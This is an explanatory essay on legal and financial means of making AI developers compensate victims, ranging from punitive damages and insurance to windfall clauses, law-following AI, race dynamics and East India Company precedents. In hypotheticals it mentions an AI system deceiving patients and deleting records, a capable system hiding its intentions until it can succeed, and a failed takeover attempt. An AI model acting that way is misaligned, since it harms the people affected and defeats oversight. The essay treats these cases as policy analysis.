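S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected from its conduct, meaning the size of each possible catastrophe times its probability. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss for which courts can award compensation. EP measures how much precautions that reduce the victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

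Suppose the developer of the clinical-trial system took a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, N is $1 billion. The system did $25 million of harm to the patients it deceived and another $25 million to hospitals whose records it deleted by mistake. Precautions that halved the deception would have cut the catastrophic risk by 40%, so EP is 0.8 for the patients. EP is 0.2 for the hospitals, so the average is 0.5.

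The patients receive $1 billion × 1/2 × 0.8/0.5, or $800 million, and the hospitals receive $200 million. Each group also receives $25 million for its actual losses. The developer therefore has much more reason to prevent deception than lost records. Weil wants this weighting because a developer might otherwise eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged.

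The $1 billion equals the risk the developer took, but the developer pays it only if a near miss happens. If it saw a 10% chance of a near miss, it would expect to pay only $100 million in punitive damages. The formula can correct for this if CT is the loss the developer should have expected beforehand, which is $5 million (10% of $50 million). The punitive damages then rise tenfold to $10 billion. But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would leave the developer paying too little on average whenever near misses are uncertain.

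The money would go to the victims, although Weil would divert part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. Once the victims had collected it, the developer could not easily take it back. But they would have to win a lawsuit first, and a $10 billion award would give the developer a strong reason to appeal for as long as it could.

As Weil accepts, the proposal would do little about catastrophes that developers expect to come without a near miss. A very capable system could hide its intentions until it was able to succeed, causing no small accidents first. On AXRP, Weil argued that a developer can rarely be sure in advance that a system will give no warning. The system might want only to finish a clinical trial and not care about getting caught, or it might attempt a takeover and fail. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might. But the most capable systems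 seem the least likely to give warning, and they are also the ones that could give a developer a decisive advantage.

The proposal would also require a large change in American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be valid. In the example, the ratio is 20 to 1, or 200 to 1 after the correction. Weil doubts that courts will make the change on their own. State legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and a statute that gave developers advance notice might make the larger awards easier to defend.

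Trout (2024) objected in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that juries would have to guess how closely each injury was related to a catastrophe. Their awards would therefore vary widely, and developers would learn little from them about which precautions to take. Developers might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay premiums whether or not an accident has happened. On AXRP, Weil suggested that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do, and allow its release only if the developer could buy that much liability insurance. If the developer later became powerful enough to defy the courts, victims could still collect from the insurer, which would remain an ordinary company.

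The premium would also give the developer a reason to be careful now. Suppose an insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying out a $20 billion policy in full. It must charge at least $200 million a year to break even. A precaution that halves the risk could save the developer $100 million a year, even if its leaders expect to be beyond the reach of the courts within a decade. Weil adds that insurers tend to be cautious, so they might restrain a developer whose leaders do not believe in catastrophic risk.

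Compulsory liability insurance would protect victims if the winning developer refused to pay, but not if Congress made it immune, because insurers pay only what the policyholder legally owes. Insurers that expected immunity would also charge lower premiums, which would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm.

Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a winner that stopped paying premiums could leave victims of an earlier accident without cover. A legislature could instead require policies that cover every accident during the insured period, no matter when the victims sue. It would also need to let victims claim directly from the insurer, and to stop the insurer from refusing to pay because the developer had broken the policy's terms.

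Insurance can make policyholders less careful, since someone else pays for the harm. In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout looked for conditions under which insurers reduce risk by more than this carelessness adds. Insurers in some industries have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. In others, they have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to take superficial safety measures to avoid liability.

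Trout concluded that a broad insurance mandate covering routine AI accidents would work badly. Trout instead recommended requiring cover only for catastrophic risks and encouraging the leading developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. One might expect a broader recommendation from Trout, who works for an AI insurer.

Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. The ban matters especially for a future winner, because a captive's reserves would in effect be the developer's own money. Even a mutual with only four or five members could have this problem if one of them won the race while the others shrank. An outside bank could hold the reserves so that the winner could not take control of them along with the insurer.

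The main limit is still the size of the policy. Commercial insurers could cover $20 billion for one company, which is 0.2% of the $10 trillion loss in the near-miss example.

### A fee for each training run

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government insure risks too large for commercial insurers. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee based on the risk. If a training run carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. The government would collect the fee before training began, without waiting for a near miss or a lawsuit.

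Someone would have to estimate the risk, and the developers know the most about their own systems. Trout proposes regularly surveying developers and outside experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Suppose 40% say the risk is above 1 in 10,000, but on average the respondents predicted that only 20% would. Everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People usually take their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so each expects their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

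A developer would still prefer a low fee to a bonus. Trout therefore suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee, having independent experts far outnumber developers, and heavily fining anyone who colludes.

A more serious weakness is that Trout would base the fee on computing power. Two developers that trained equally large models could then pay the same, even if one was much more careful. Trout criticizes the fees that the US government once charged nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output. On AXRP, Weil objected to a general AI tax on similar grounds, preferring a policy that charges developers for unsafe systems rather than for AI in general. The fee could vary with each developer's precautions, but outside experts may know little about them.

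The fee would also do more to deter developers than to compensate victims. Trout wants the government to spend the money on safety research through quadratic financing, a matching system that favors projects with many supporters. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would therefore receive $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million.

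After a disaster, the government would have to pay victims out of its general budget. Trout acknowledges that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe. The fee would still act as a deterrent in that case, because the developer would already have paid it. But once the developer had paid the fee for a training run, the fee would give it no further reason to be careful with the finished model, except to keep later fees down.

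### Would the losers pay for the winner?

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other leading developers should pay the rest. The idea comes from the state funds that protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by figures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI.

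Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets does $500 billion of damage. It pays everything it has, and its three rivals owe the remaining $300 billion. If the formula assigns them 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk, they pay $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. Friedman hopes that sharing liability would lead developers to monitor one another, agree on outside audits and share tools that make AI safer.

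Friedman considers several rules for when the rivals would have to pay, and the choice affects what happens if a rich winner refuses to pay. Under the simplest rule, the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. If a winner with $3 trillion refused to pay a $500 billion judgment, its rivals would owe nothing because it still had money, and the victims would receive nothing.

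Under another rule, the losing developers would pay the part of any judgment above a fixed sum. If that sum were $100 billion and the judgment were $500 billion, the winner would owe $100 billion and the losers $400 billion, even though the winner could afford the whole amount. If the winner refused to pay its part, the victims would collect only from the losers. Friedman suggests treating the losers' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay, but the losers would then have the same trouble collecting from the winner as the victims do.

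Friedman favors some flexibility because bankruptcy could destroy a developer that was close to an important safety discovery, or transfer its technology to a less scrupulous company. The winner of the race would be the developer most likely to qualify for such an exception. The version that best protects victims against a powerful winner would therefore also most often make the winner's competitors pay.

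Competitors that had lost the race might not have $400 billion either. Their customers and staff could have left for the winner, and their computing hardware might no longer be worth much. A fund that all developers paid into beforehand would avoid this problem. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank customers, charges banks in advance, whereas most state funds for failed insurers collect only after a failure. With advance payments, the winner would have paid in while it was still one competitor among several, and victims could claim from the fund without first proving that anyone was bankrupt.

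The better argument for Friedman's plan is that rivals that expected to pay for the leader's accidents would have a reason to monitor the leader and object to its risks while they could still influence it. They might not be able to monitor it well, however, because a leader has little reason to show its competitors how its systems work.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the profit-sharing promise that Leike criticized. The promise covers only profits that a company could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, not to pay damages, but anyone trying to enforce the promise would face the same difficulty as a creditor trying to collect a judgment.

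The share that the developer gives away would rise with its profits, measured against the output of the world economy:

| Part of the developer's profits, as a share of world output | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a developer that earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. The developer keeps the first $268 billion. It gives away 1% of the next $2.4 trillion ($24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of about $488 billion.

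The promise costs little when a developer makes it. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million for a developer with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060. This may make developers willing to sign early, but the money stays with them until they have won. O'Keefe and colleagues also admit that a developer might find loopholes or ignore the clause, and that the clause alone probably could not solve the second problem.

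### When breaking the promise is cheaper

A simpler clause would require a developer to pay 10% of its profits above some threshold. If those profits are $5 trillion, the developer owes $500 billion. If it refuses to pay and spends $5 billion on lawyers, its expected cost is $5 billion plus $500 billion times the probability that it is forced to pay in full. Refusing therefore costs less than paying if that probability is below 99%.

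This calculation leaves out the harm to the developer's reputation and its relations with governments, staff and investors, which could outweigh the savings. But a good contract is still not enough, because if losing in court costs the developer no more than keeping its promise, even a small chance of winning can make it worthwhile to fight the claim.

The problem is worse if the developer breaks the promise before it has earned a windfall, because a court must then value profits that do not exist yet. An English court would estimate the chance that the profits would have arrived and award that fraction of them, or nothing if it considered the chance merely speculative.

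Suppose the developer privately thinks it has a 50% chance of a windfall, and so expects the promise to cost it $250 billion on average. A skeptical judge puts the chance at 1% and awards $5 billion. After paying the judgment, the developer is still $245 billion better off, by its own estimate, than if it had kept the promise.

A developer that had signed a clause promising money from a future windfall could avoid paying by selling its most promising division to a company that had not signed. If the buyer paid in its own shares and the developer passed them on to its shareholders, those shareholders would still own much of the windfall. The recipient of the promised money would have to prove how valuable the division was, using evidence that the developer controls.

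An English court can order specific performance, which means making a company do what it promised rather than pay damages. But courts usually refuse if damages would be an adequate substitute, as they may well be for a promise of money. They also refuse if the order would force the developer to break a contract with a good-faith buyer, or if the person asking gave nothing in return for the promise. A clause written as a pure gift would therefore be especially weak, but the recipient could avoid that problem by giving the developer something in exchange.

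**Expert valuation.** The clause could name a panel of experts to decide how likely a windfall was, so that a skeptical judge would not have to. English courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the developer would try to appoint experts who doubted that AI would advance quickly, and even well-informed experts disagree widely about how fast it will. The developer would also know more about its systems than the panel did. The panel's estimate would probably be better than a judge's guess, but a developer could still profit whenever the experts underestimated the likelihood of a windfall.

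**Unique shares.** The developer could promise the recipient a special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. An English court would be more willing to order the developer to hand over these shares than ordinary ones, because money could not replace them. Handing them over at signing would be safer still, since the recipient would already own part of the company when the windfall came. The shares would need protection against moves such as shifting profits to another company or issuing new shares that are paid first. They would be worth little if the winner could defy the courts that enforce shareholders' rights.

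**Securitized claims.** O'Keefe suggests turning the right to payment into a security, which the recipient could sell before the race ended. Suppose the right would pay $500 billion if there were a windfall, with a 10% chance of a windfall and a 50% chance of collecting if one occurred. Ignoring the delay before payment, investors might pay up to $25 billion for it. The recipient could keep that money even if the winner later paid nothing.

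The sale would also help in court, because a judge could hardly call the windfall speculation if investors were paying billions of dollars for the right, and the investors could afford to sue. Of the three proposals, this one best protects the public against a winner that escapes collection, since the public would have its money early and the investors would bear the loss. However, the developer would gain as much as before from breaking its promise, and investors who feared this would pay less.

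### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

A developer that replaced its staff with AI would have fewer employees who could refuse to help it break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) proposed building AI agents that obey the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the proposal, the agents should reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe contrasted such agents with "AI henchmen", which are completely loyal and willing to break the law.

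Suppose a court orders the winner to pay $50 billion, and its executives decide to hide the money. They tell one AI agent to move cash to a secret account, another to falsify the company's records, and a third to lock the marshals out of a data center. Law-following agents would refuse all three requests. The executives would have to do the work themselves or find people willing to help, which would be slow and create witnesses.

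Law-following AI agents would still help the developer with anything lawful, such as filing appeals, looking for loopholes and drafting a bill to give it immunity. They might not pay the judgment on their own initiative, because the proposal asks them to refuse illegal orders, not to enforce the law against their owners. Law-following AI would therefore do more to stop a developer from defying a court than from outspending its opponents.

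The main objection to relying on law-following AI is that the developer controls the training. A company that could build a law-following system could probably also build a disobedient one or retrain the one it had, and it would be most tempted to do so once it had a decisive advantage. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before trusting them with government power. But testing the systems a developer sells reveals little about any others it uses internally.

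A legislature could make it illegal to remove this safeguard. Law-following agents would then refuse to help train a successor without it, and a developer that relied on them for its research would need human engineers to do the training. This could make retraining much harder, but only if the safeguard was in place before the agents took over the research and no copy without it already existed.

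Building a system that follows the law in general may also be difficult. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to AI, and that actions that are harmless when humans do them could be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, part of an earlier series by O'Keefe, argued that building a law-following AI must be harder than building one that accepts an off switch, because a law could require it to accept one.

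These difficulties are smaller for a final judgment than for the law as a whole. A judgment names the debtor and the sum, so an agent would not need to settle a subtle legal question before refusing to hide the money. It would still need a reliable way to check that the judgment was genuine and that no higher court had suspended it, and to decide which country's courts to obey if two disagreed.

The law itself might also change. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce laws as well as follow them. If the winner's own systems did much of that work for the government, they could shape the rules they were supposed to obey. If the law then cancelled the winner's debts, even an agent that followed the law perfectly would not help creditors collect them.

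## Whether a lead would outlast a lawsuit

Securing payment in advance matters most if a developer could pull far ahead during a lawsuit against it. Large damages cases take years. If rivals normally caught up within months, the defendant would probably still be an ordinary company when the judgment fell due.

### How a lead of months could become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument for a lasting lead in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected AI systems to reach a crossover point, after which most of their further improvement would come from their own work and progress would accelerate. A project that reached this point a few months before its nearest rival could be far ahead by the time the rival got there, and could use its systems to stop the rival from catching up. Bostrom thought the leading project might gain a decisive advantage this way even if the process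 was not especially fast.

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rival, and the abilities of both companies' systems, on some scale, double every six months. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. The same three-month lead would make them eight times as capable if abilities doubled every month, and more than 8,000 times as capable if abilities doubled every week. In each case the rival reaches every level three months after the leader, but the leader gets much more done in those three months when abilities double faster.

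*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such a runaway lead the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to do most or all AI research, and to overcome shortages of computing power by designing better chips. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons. He thinks AI systems could go from roughly human-level to much better in a few months.

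In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that a leader could gain such an advantage even if AI improved gradually. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider it likely that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth about five years of ordinary progress.

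MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people and institutions would not speed up to match the pace of technological change. They compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a six-year lawsuit would span 60 years' worth of change, as if a court were ruling in 2026 on an accident from 1966.

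### Why rivals might keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a slight lead would be enough to overwhelm rivals. Very advanced AI might overwhelm anyone who had only today's systems, but not a rival one step behind. If AI improves through many small steps, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15.

They also give reasons why such a gap might never open. More data and computing power may bring smaller and smaller gains, so the leader has to work harder for each advance than its followers do. Followers can also train their systems on the answers the leader's model gives to customers, a technique called distillation, or steal the model itself. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

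If a foreign government stole the winner's best model and had the chips and staff to use it, the winner would lose its lead over that government. But the theft might not help a creditor at home. The winner's own government could become more anxious to protect the company, because it would face a foreign rival with the same technology.

Military strength also depends on physical production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that a country needs large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, as well as better software. Factories take time to build. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories take two years to produce as many factories again, and three quarters of them work on this, so the number of factories grows by 75% every two years, or about fivefold during a six-year lawsuit. That would be extraordinary growth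 for an economy, but it is slow compared with software that doubles every month. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that industry could eventually double every few months or even faster.

Even a far more productive developer could still be small compared with the rest of the world. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of $1 billion. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Today's leading developers spend far more than $1 billion, so they would need a much smaller increase to match them. Christiano agreed that very fast progress could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant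 company's assets than the company was to seize other people's. A government able to confiscate those assets could also collect a court judgment from the company.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider their case conclusive. AI could find ways to train better models with the same chips, and nobody knows how soon such gains would run out. It could also help developers protect their models from thieves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reported in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that experts still disagreed. Some think one country could quickly gain a decisive advantage, while others expect espionage or military countermeasures to erase it.

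Much of this debate is about whether a country could dominate the world, but a developer could escape a judgment with far less power. The shortage of drones and factories is a good reason to doubt that a company could defeat an army, but a government might still come to depend on the company's software.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

The leading developers were close together in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 in October, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic reached 174 in November with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

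There are more measurements of the gap between closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. This gap matters to a creditor because governments, rival companies and victims' lawyers can run a downloaded model. If the gap is small, the winner cannot keep its advantage for long.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

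Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI compares overall scores, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

| What was compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
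|---|---|
| Overall score, best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Overall score, best American open-weight model, same day (Raschka) | 6 months |
| Overall score, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
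| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models may be further behind than their public test scores suggest, because the gap is longer on private tests. The gap is also longer than average in cybersecurity, and cyberattacks would probably be especially useful to a developer that wanted to defy a state.

Mozilla's figures suggest the gap could close. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can. The task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months. But the length open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Such a short trend may not last, and Mozilla is a longtime supporter of open software.

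If the leader keeps improving, its rivals could stay three months behind for 20 years, so a short lag doesn't show that the lead will end soon. The better evidence against a lasting lead is that the company in first place keeps changing. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a narrow lead in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it in March. Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October, before Anthropic took it alone in November. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch. The leaders' scores don't yet show any of them pulling away from the others, but the prediction was about the years that follow.

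None of these measurements shows how far ahead a developer's unreleased models are. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company used a model internally for five months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it three months after the release. The real gap would be eight months, unless the open-weight developer had also kept its model private for a while. This uncertainty is greatest in the case that should worry a creditor most, where a developer's AI is rapidly improving itself. The developer might keep its best systems for its own research, and the public scores would still show a close race.

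### How long large damages cases take

The Exxon Valdez case shows how long a rich defendant can keep a claim in court. The tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. In 1994, a jury awarded fishermen, Alaska Natives and others $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed, and the case went back and forth between the trial judge and the appeals court, which cut the award to $2.5 billion in 2006. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court reduced it to $507.5 million, more than 19 years after the spill. The two sides then argued over interest for another year.

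The delay was very good for Exxon, which ended up owing about a tenth of what the jury had awarded, before interest. But Exxon was one of the world's most valuable companies throughout, and it was no more able to defy the courts in 2008 than in 1989. Exxon also settled some claims sooner, agreeing in 1991 to pay the federal and Alaskan governments $900 million over ten years.

A more recent case, involving a car's software, took more than six years to get from crash to verdict. In April 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

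Settlements can be much faster. Authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 began to receive money a little over two years later. That wait is still more than twice the longest gap in the table. At the current pace, rivals would have time to match both the system that caused an accident and several of its successors before a jury heard the case.

### From accident to payment

Suppose a leading developer runs an AI agent for electricity companies, and the agent causes a blackout across several states that kills people and does $50 billion in damage. The timeline below assumes the case moves a little faster than the one against Tesla, and compares two ways the race might go.

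| Time since the blackout | The lawsuit | If the lead fades | If the lead keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | The developer is three months ahead | The developer is three months ahead |
| 6 months | Victims sue | Rivals have matched the system that caused the blackout | AI does most of the developer's research |
| 2 years | The judge lets the case go ahead, and the lawyers exchange documents | A rival has taken first place | Rivals can no longer catch up |
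| 5 years | The victims win, and the court enters judgment | The developer is one of several large companies | Officials are afraid to confront the developer |
| 5 years and 1 month | The victims can start to collect, unless the developer posts a bond | The developer posts a bond and appeals | The developer refuses to post a bond or pay |
| 7 years | The last appeal ends | The victims get their money | The victims have a judgment that nobody will enforce |

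The victims are most at risk in the first five years, before an appeal bond can protect them. If a bond is in place, a developer that pulls far ahead of its rivals in the sixth year could no longer escape this judgment by force, though it might still persuade Congress to end the claim. However, few providers could back a $50 billion bond.

If the developer took a permanent lead within a year of the blackout, no ordinary lawsuit would finish in time, and the victims might not have time to settle. If it took 15 years, nearly any case would be over except one as long as Exxon's. So someone can believe a permanent lead is possible and still expect victims of an accident in 2027 to be paid.

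### When delay helps the victims

How much a delay hurts the victims depends on whether the developer is more likely to escape or to fall behind. Suppose that in each year of the lawsuit, the developer has a probability *a* of becoming permanently too powerful to collect from, and a probability *b* of losing its lead for good. If neither happens, it faces the same odds the next year. The probability that it has escaped after *T* years is:

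a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^T]

| Length of the lawsuit | Chance of escape if a = 5% and b = 30% | Chance of escape if a = 20% and b = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 34% |
| 5 years | 13% | 55% |
| 7 years | 14% | 61% |
| 19 years | 14% | 67% |

If rivals usually catch up, as in the middle column, stretching the case from five years to 19 barely helps the developer, because it has probably lost its lead by year five. If the leader usually pulls away, each early year of delay hurts the victims. The probabilities are invented, and the close race of 2026 fits the middle column better, but the odds could change quickly if AI took over most AI research.

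Waiting can even help the victims if the developer's power is temporary. Two years after the blackout, the armed forces might rely on the developer's systems and have no alternative, so officials would be reluctant to let a marshal seize its data centers. By the seventh year, two other companies might sell equally good systems, and the government could enforce the judgment without putting its own operations at risk.

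Victims who won at the height of the developer's power could also wait to collect. A money judgment in California lasts ten years, normally accrues interest, and can be renewed by the creditor. As long as the victims kept renewing the judgment, they could collect whenever officials became willing to enforce it.

A developer that loses its lead may also lose much of its money. Exxon still had oil fields and refineries 19 years after the spill, but an AI developer's value depends heavily on having better models than its competitors. If a $3 trillion company lost 90% of its value, it would still be worth $300 billion and could probably pay the $50 billion. If it lost 99%, it would be worth only $30 billion, and the obstacle to collecting would be the developer's lack of money rather than its power.

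## What happened when courts faced companies and states with power of their own

Even if victims win in court before a developer takes a decisive lead, someone still has to enforce the judgment against a rich and useful company. No AI developer has yet refused to pay such a judgment, but courts have heard claims against a trading company with its own army, an oil monopoly, a billionaire's social network and a sovereign state. One of these defendants paid within about two months, one held out for 14 years, and some claimants never got anything.

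### The East India Company ignores the House of Lords

The English East India Company was a private company with a royal monopoly on England's trade with Asia. In the 1660s, a London merchant named Thomas Skinner complained that its agents in Sumatra had seized his ship, his goods, his house and an island he had bought from the local ruler. King Charles II sent the complaint to the House of Lords, which heard it directly rather than on appeal from a lower court.

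The Lords found for Skinner in March 1668. A committee proposed damages of £28,522, but the House cut them to £5,000 and ordered the Company to pay in installments, the first within two days. According to William Foster's introduction to Sainsbury's *A Calendar of the Court Minutes etc. of the East India Company* (1929), the Company ignored the order. It could easily have paid, since its sales in one month of the following year brought in £328,780, more than 65 times the award.

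The Company felt safe because the House of Commons had taken its side. Several members of the Commons also belonged to the Company, and one speaker in Grey's *Debates in 1668* argued that they would have to pay the award personally. On May 9, the Commons resolved that anyone who helped carry out the Lords' order would be "a betrayer of the rights and liberties of the commons of England", according to *Proceedings in Parliament (1668-81)*. An officer who tried to collect Skinner's money under that order would have had to defy the Commons.

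The Commons also raised the serious legal objection that the Lords, by trying the case first, had left no higher court to correct their mistakes. The judges had advised the Lords that ordinary courts could deal with the ship and the goods, though not with the house and island. The Company complained that the Lords had given it no time to bring its witnesses from Asia.

The Commons then ordered Skinner's arrest. Sir Samuel Barnardiston had presented the Company's petition to the Commons, and the Lords fined him £300 and held him in custody until August. The government's accounts recorded his fine as paid, but he told the Commons that neither he nor anyone on his behalf had paid it. In February 1670, the king asked both Houses to erase their records of the case so that "no memory may remain of this dispute". They did, which cancelled the award. Skinner kept asking for redress until he died.

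Skinner may not have deserved the money. Paley (2017), in *Peers, Politics and the Price of Pepper*, checked his claims and concluded that he was an unscrupulous opportunist and something of a fantasist. Paley also found that Presbyterians had used the quarrel to delay a new law against their religious meetings. But nobody had disproved Skinner's case when the Company refused to pay. The Company avoided paying because two parts of the state disagreed about who had the right to judge the case.

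The Company behaved differently toward a creditor backed by the government. In the same years, it lost a dispute over import duties on calico, a cotton cloth. It considered asking for a new trial, but in July 1669 it approved a first payment of £6,000, more than Skinner's entire award, and it soon agreed to pay the duty on all future cargoes. It had little choice, because it had to bring its goods through English customs to sell them.

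### The Nawab of the Carnatic sues a company with an army

A century later, the Company governed large parts of India. Muhammad Ali, the Nawab (or Nabob) of the Carnatic, a region in the southeast, had borrowed heavily from the Company and its officials to pay for wars. In 1781, he signed over his territory's revenues to the Company for the duration of a war with the neighboring state of Mysore. The war ended in 1784, but the Company kept collecting. The Nawab sued in the Court of Chancery in London. He claimed the Company had taken more than he owed, and asked the court to examine the accounts and award him the balance.

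The Company's lawyers answered that both sides were sovereigns, and that no ordinary court could judge a treaty between them. Lord Chancellor Thurlow rejected this defense in 1791 because nothing in the pleadings showed that the Company was more than a corporation created by English law. The judges who replaced him accepted it in 1793, holding that the Company had acted as an independent state and that its agreement with the Nawab was political rather than commercial (Davis 2022, *Empire in Equity*).

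The court therefore never worked out what the Company owed. The Nawab died in 1795, before the House of Lords decided his appeal, and in 1801 the Company forced through a treaty that gave it control of the whole Carnatic.

The more the Company acted like a government, the more easily it could defend itself in court by arguing that its debts were matters of state. An AI developer would struggle to use this argument today. The Company's charter expressly let it wage war and make treaties, and the Nawab was a foreign ruler suing over a wartime alliance, whereas a person injured by a commercial AI product has no treaty with the developer. But a developer that ran a government's cyber operations might make a similar argument about the harm those operations caused.

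Judges also worried openly about whether anyone would obey them. In *Secretary of State in Council of India v Kamachee Boye Sahab* (1859), the Privy Council, the highest court for British territories overseas, ruled on the Company's seizure of the Indian state of Tanjore. Lord Kingsdown said that ordinary courts had neither the means of deciding what was right between independent states "nor the power of enforcing any decision which they may make." A judge who expects defiance may prefer to find that the case lies outside the court's authority, which leaves the claimant without a judgment.

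A claimant with powerful friends did better than the Nawab. In 1763, the Company was refusing to pay Robert Clive, who had conquered Bengal for it, an annual income that the Nawab of Bengal had granted him. Thurlow, then a rising lawyer, advised the Company that Chancery could not hear such a claim. Clive's advisers, including two former attorneys general, told him that it could. According to Davis, the Company seems to have feared a defeat in court and a public scandal, and it agreed to pay Clive for ten years. The legal doubt was much the same in both disputes, but Clive was a more dangerous opponent in London, and Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts that this kind of difference would affect the outcome.

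### How Parliament brought the Company under control

The East India Company came to claim sovereignty gradually. Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. At first, the directors treated their powers as a privilege from the Crown. In 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company. By the 1770s, after the conquest of Bengal, they spoke only of rights, which they treated as the Company's own. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 50,000 soldiers, and by 1800 its forces were larger than England's.

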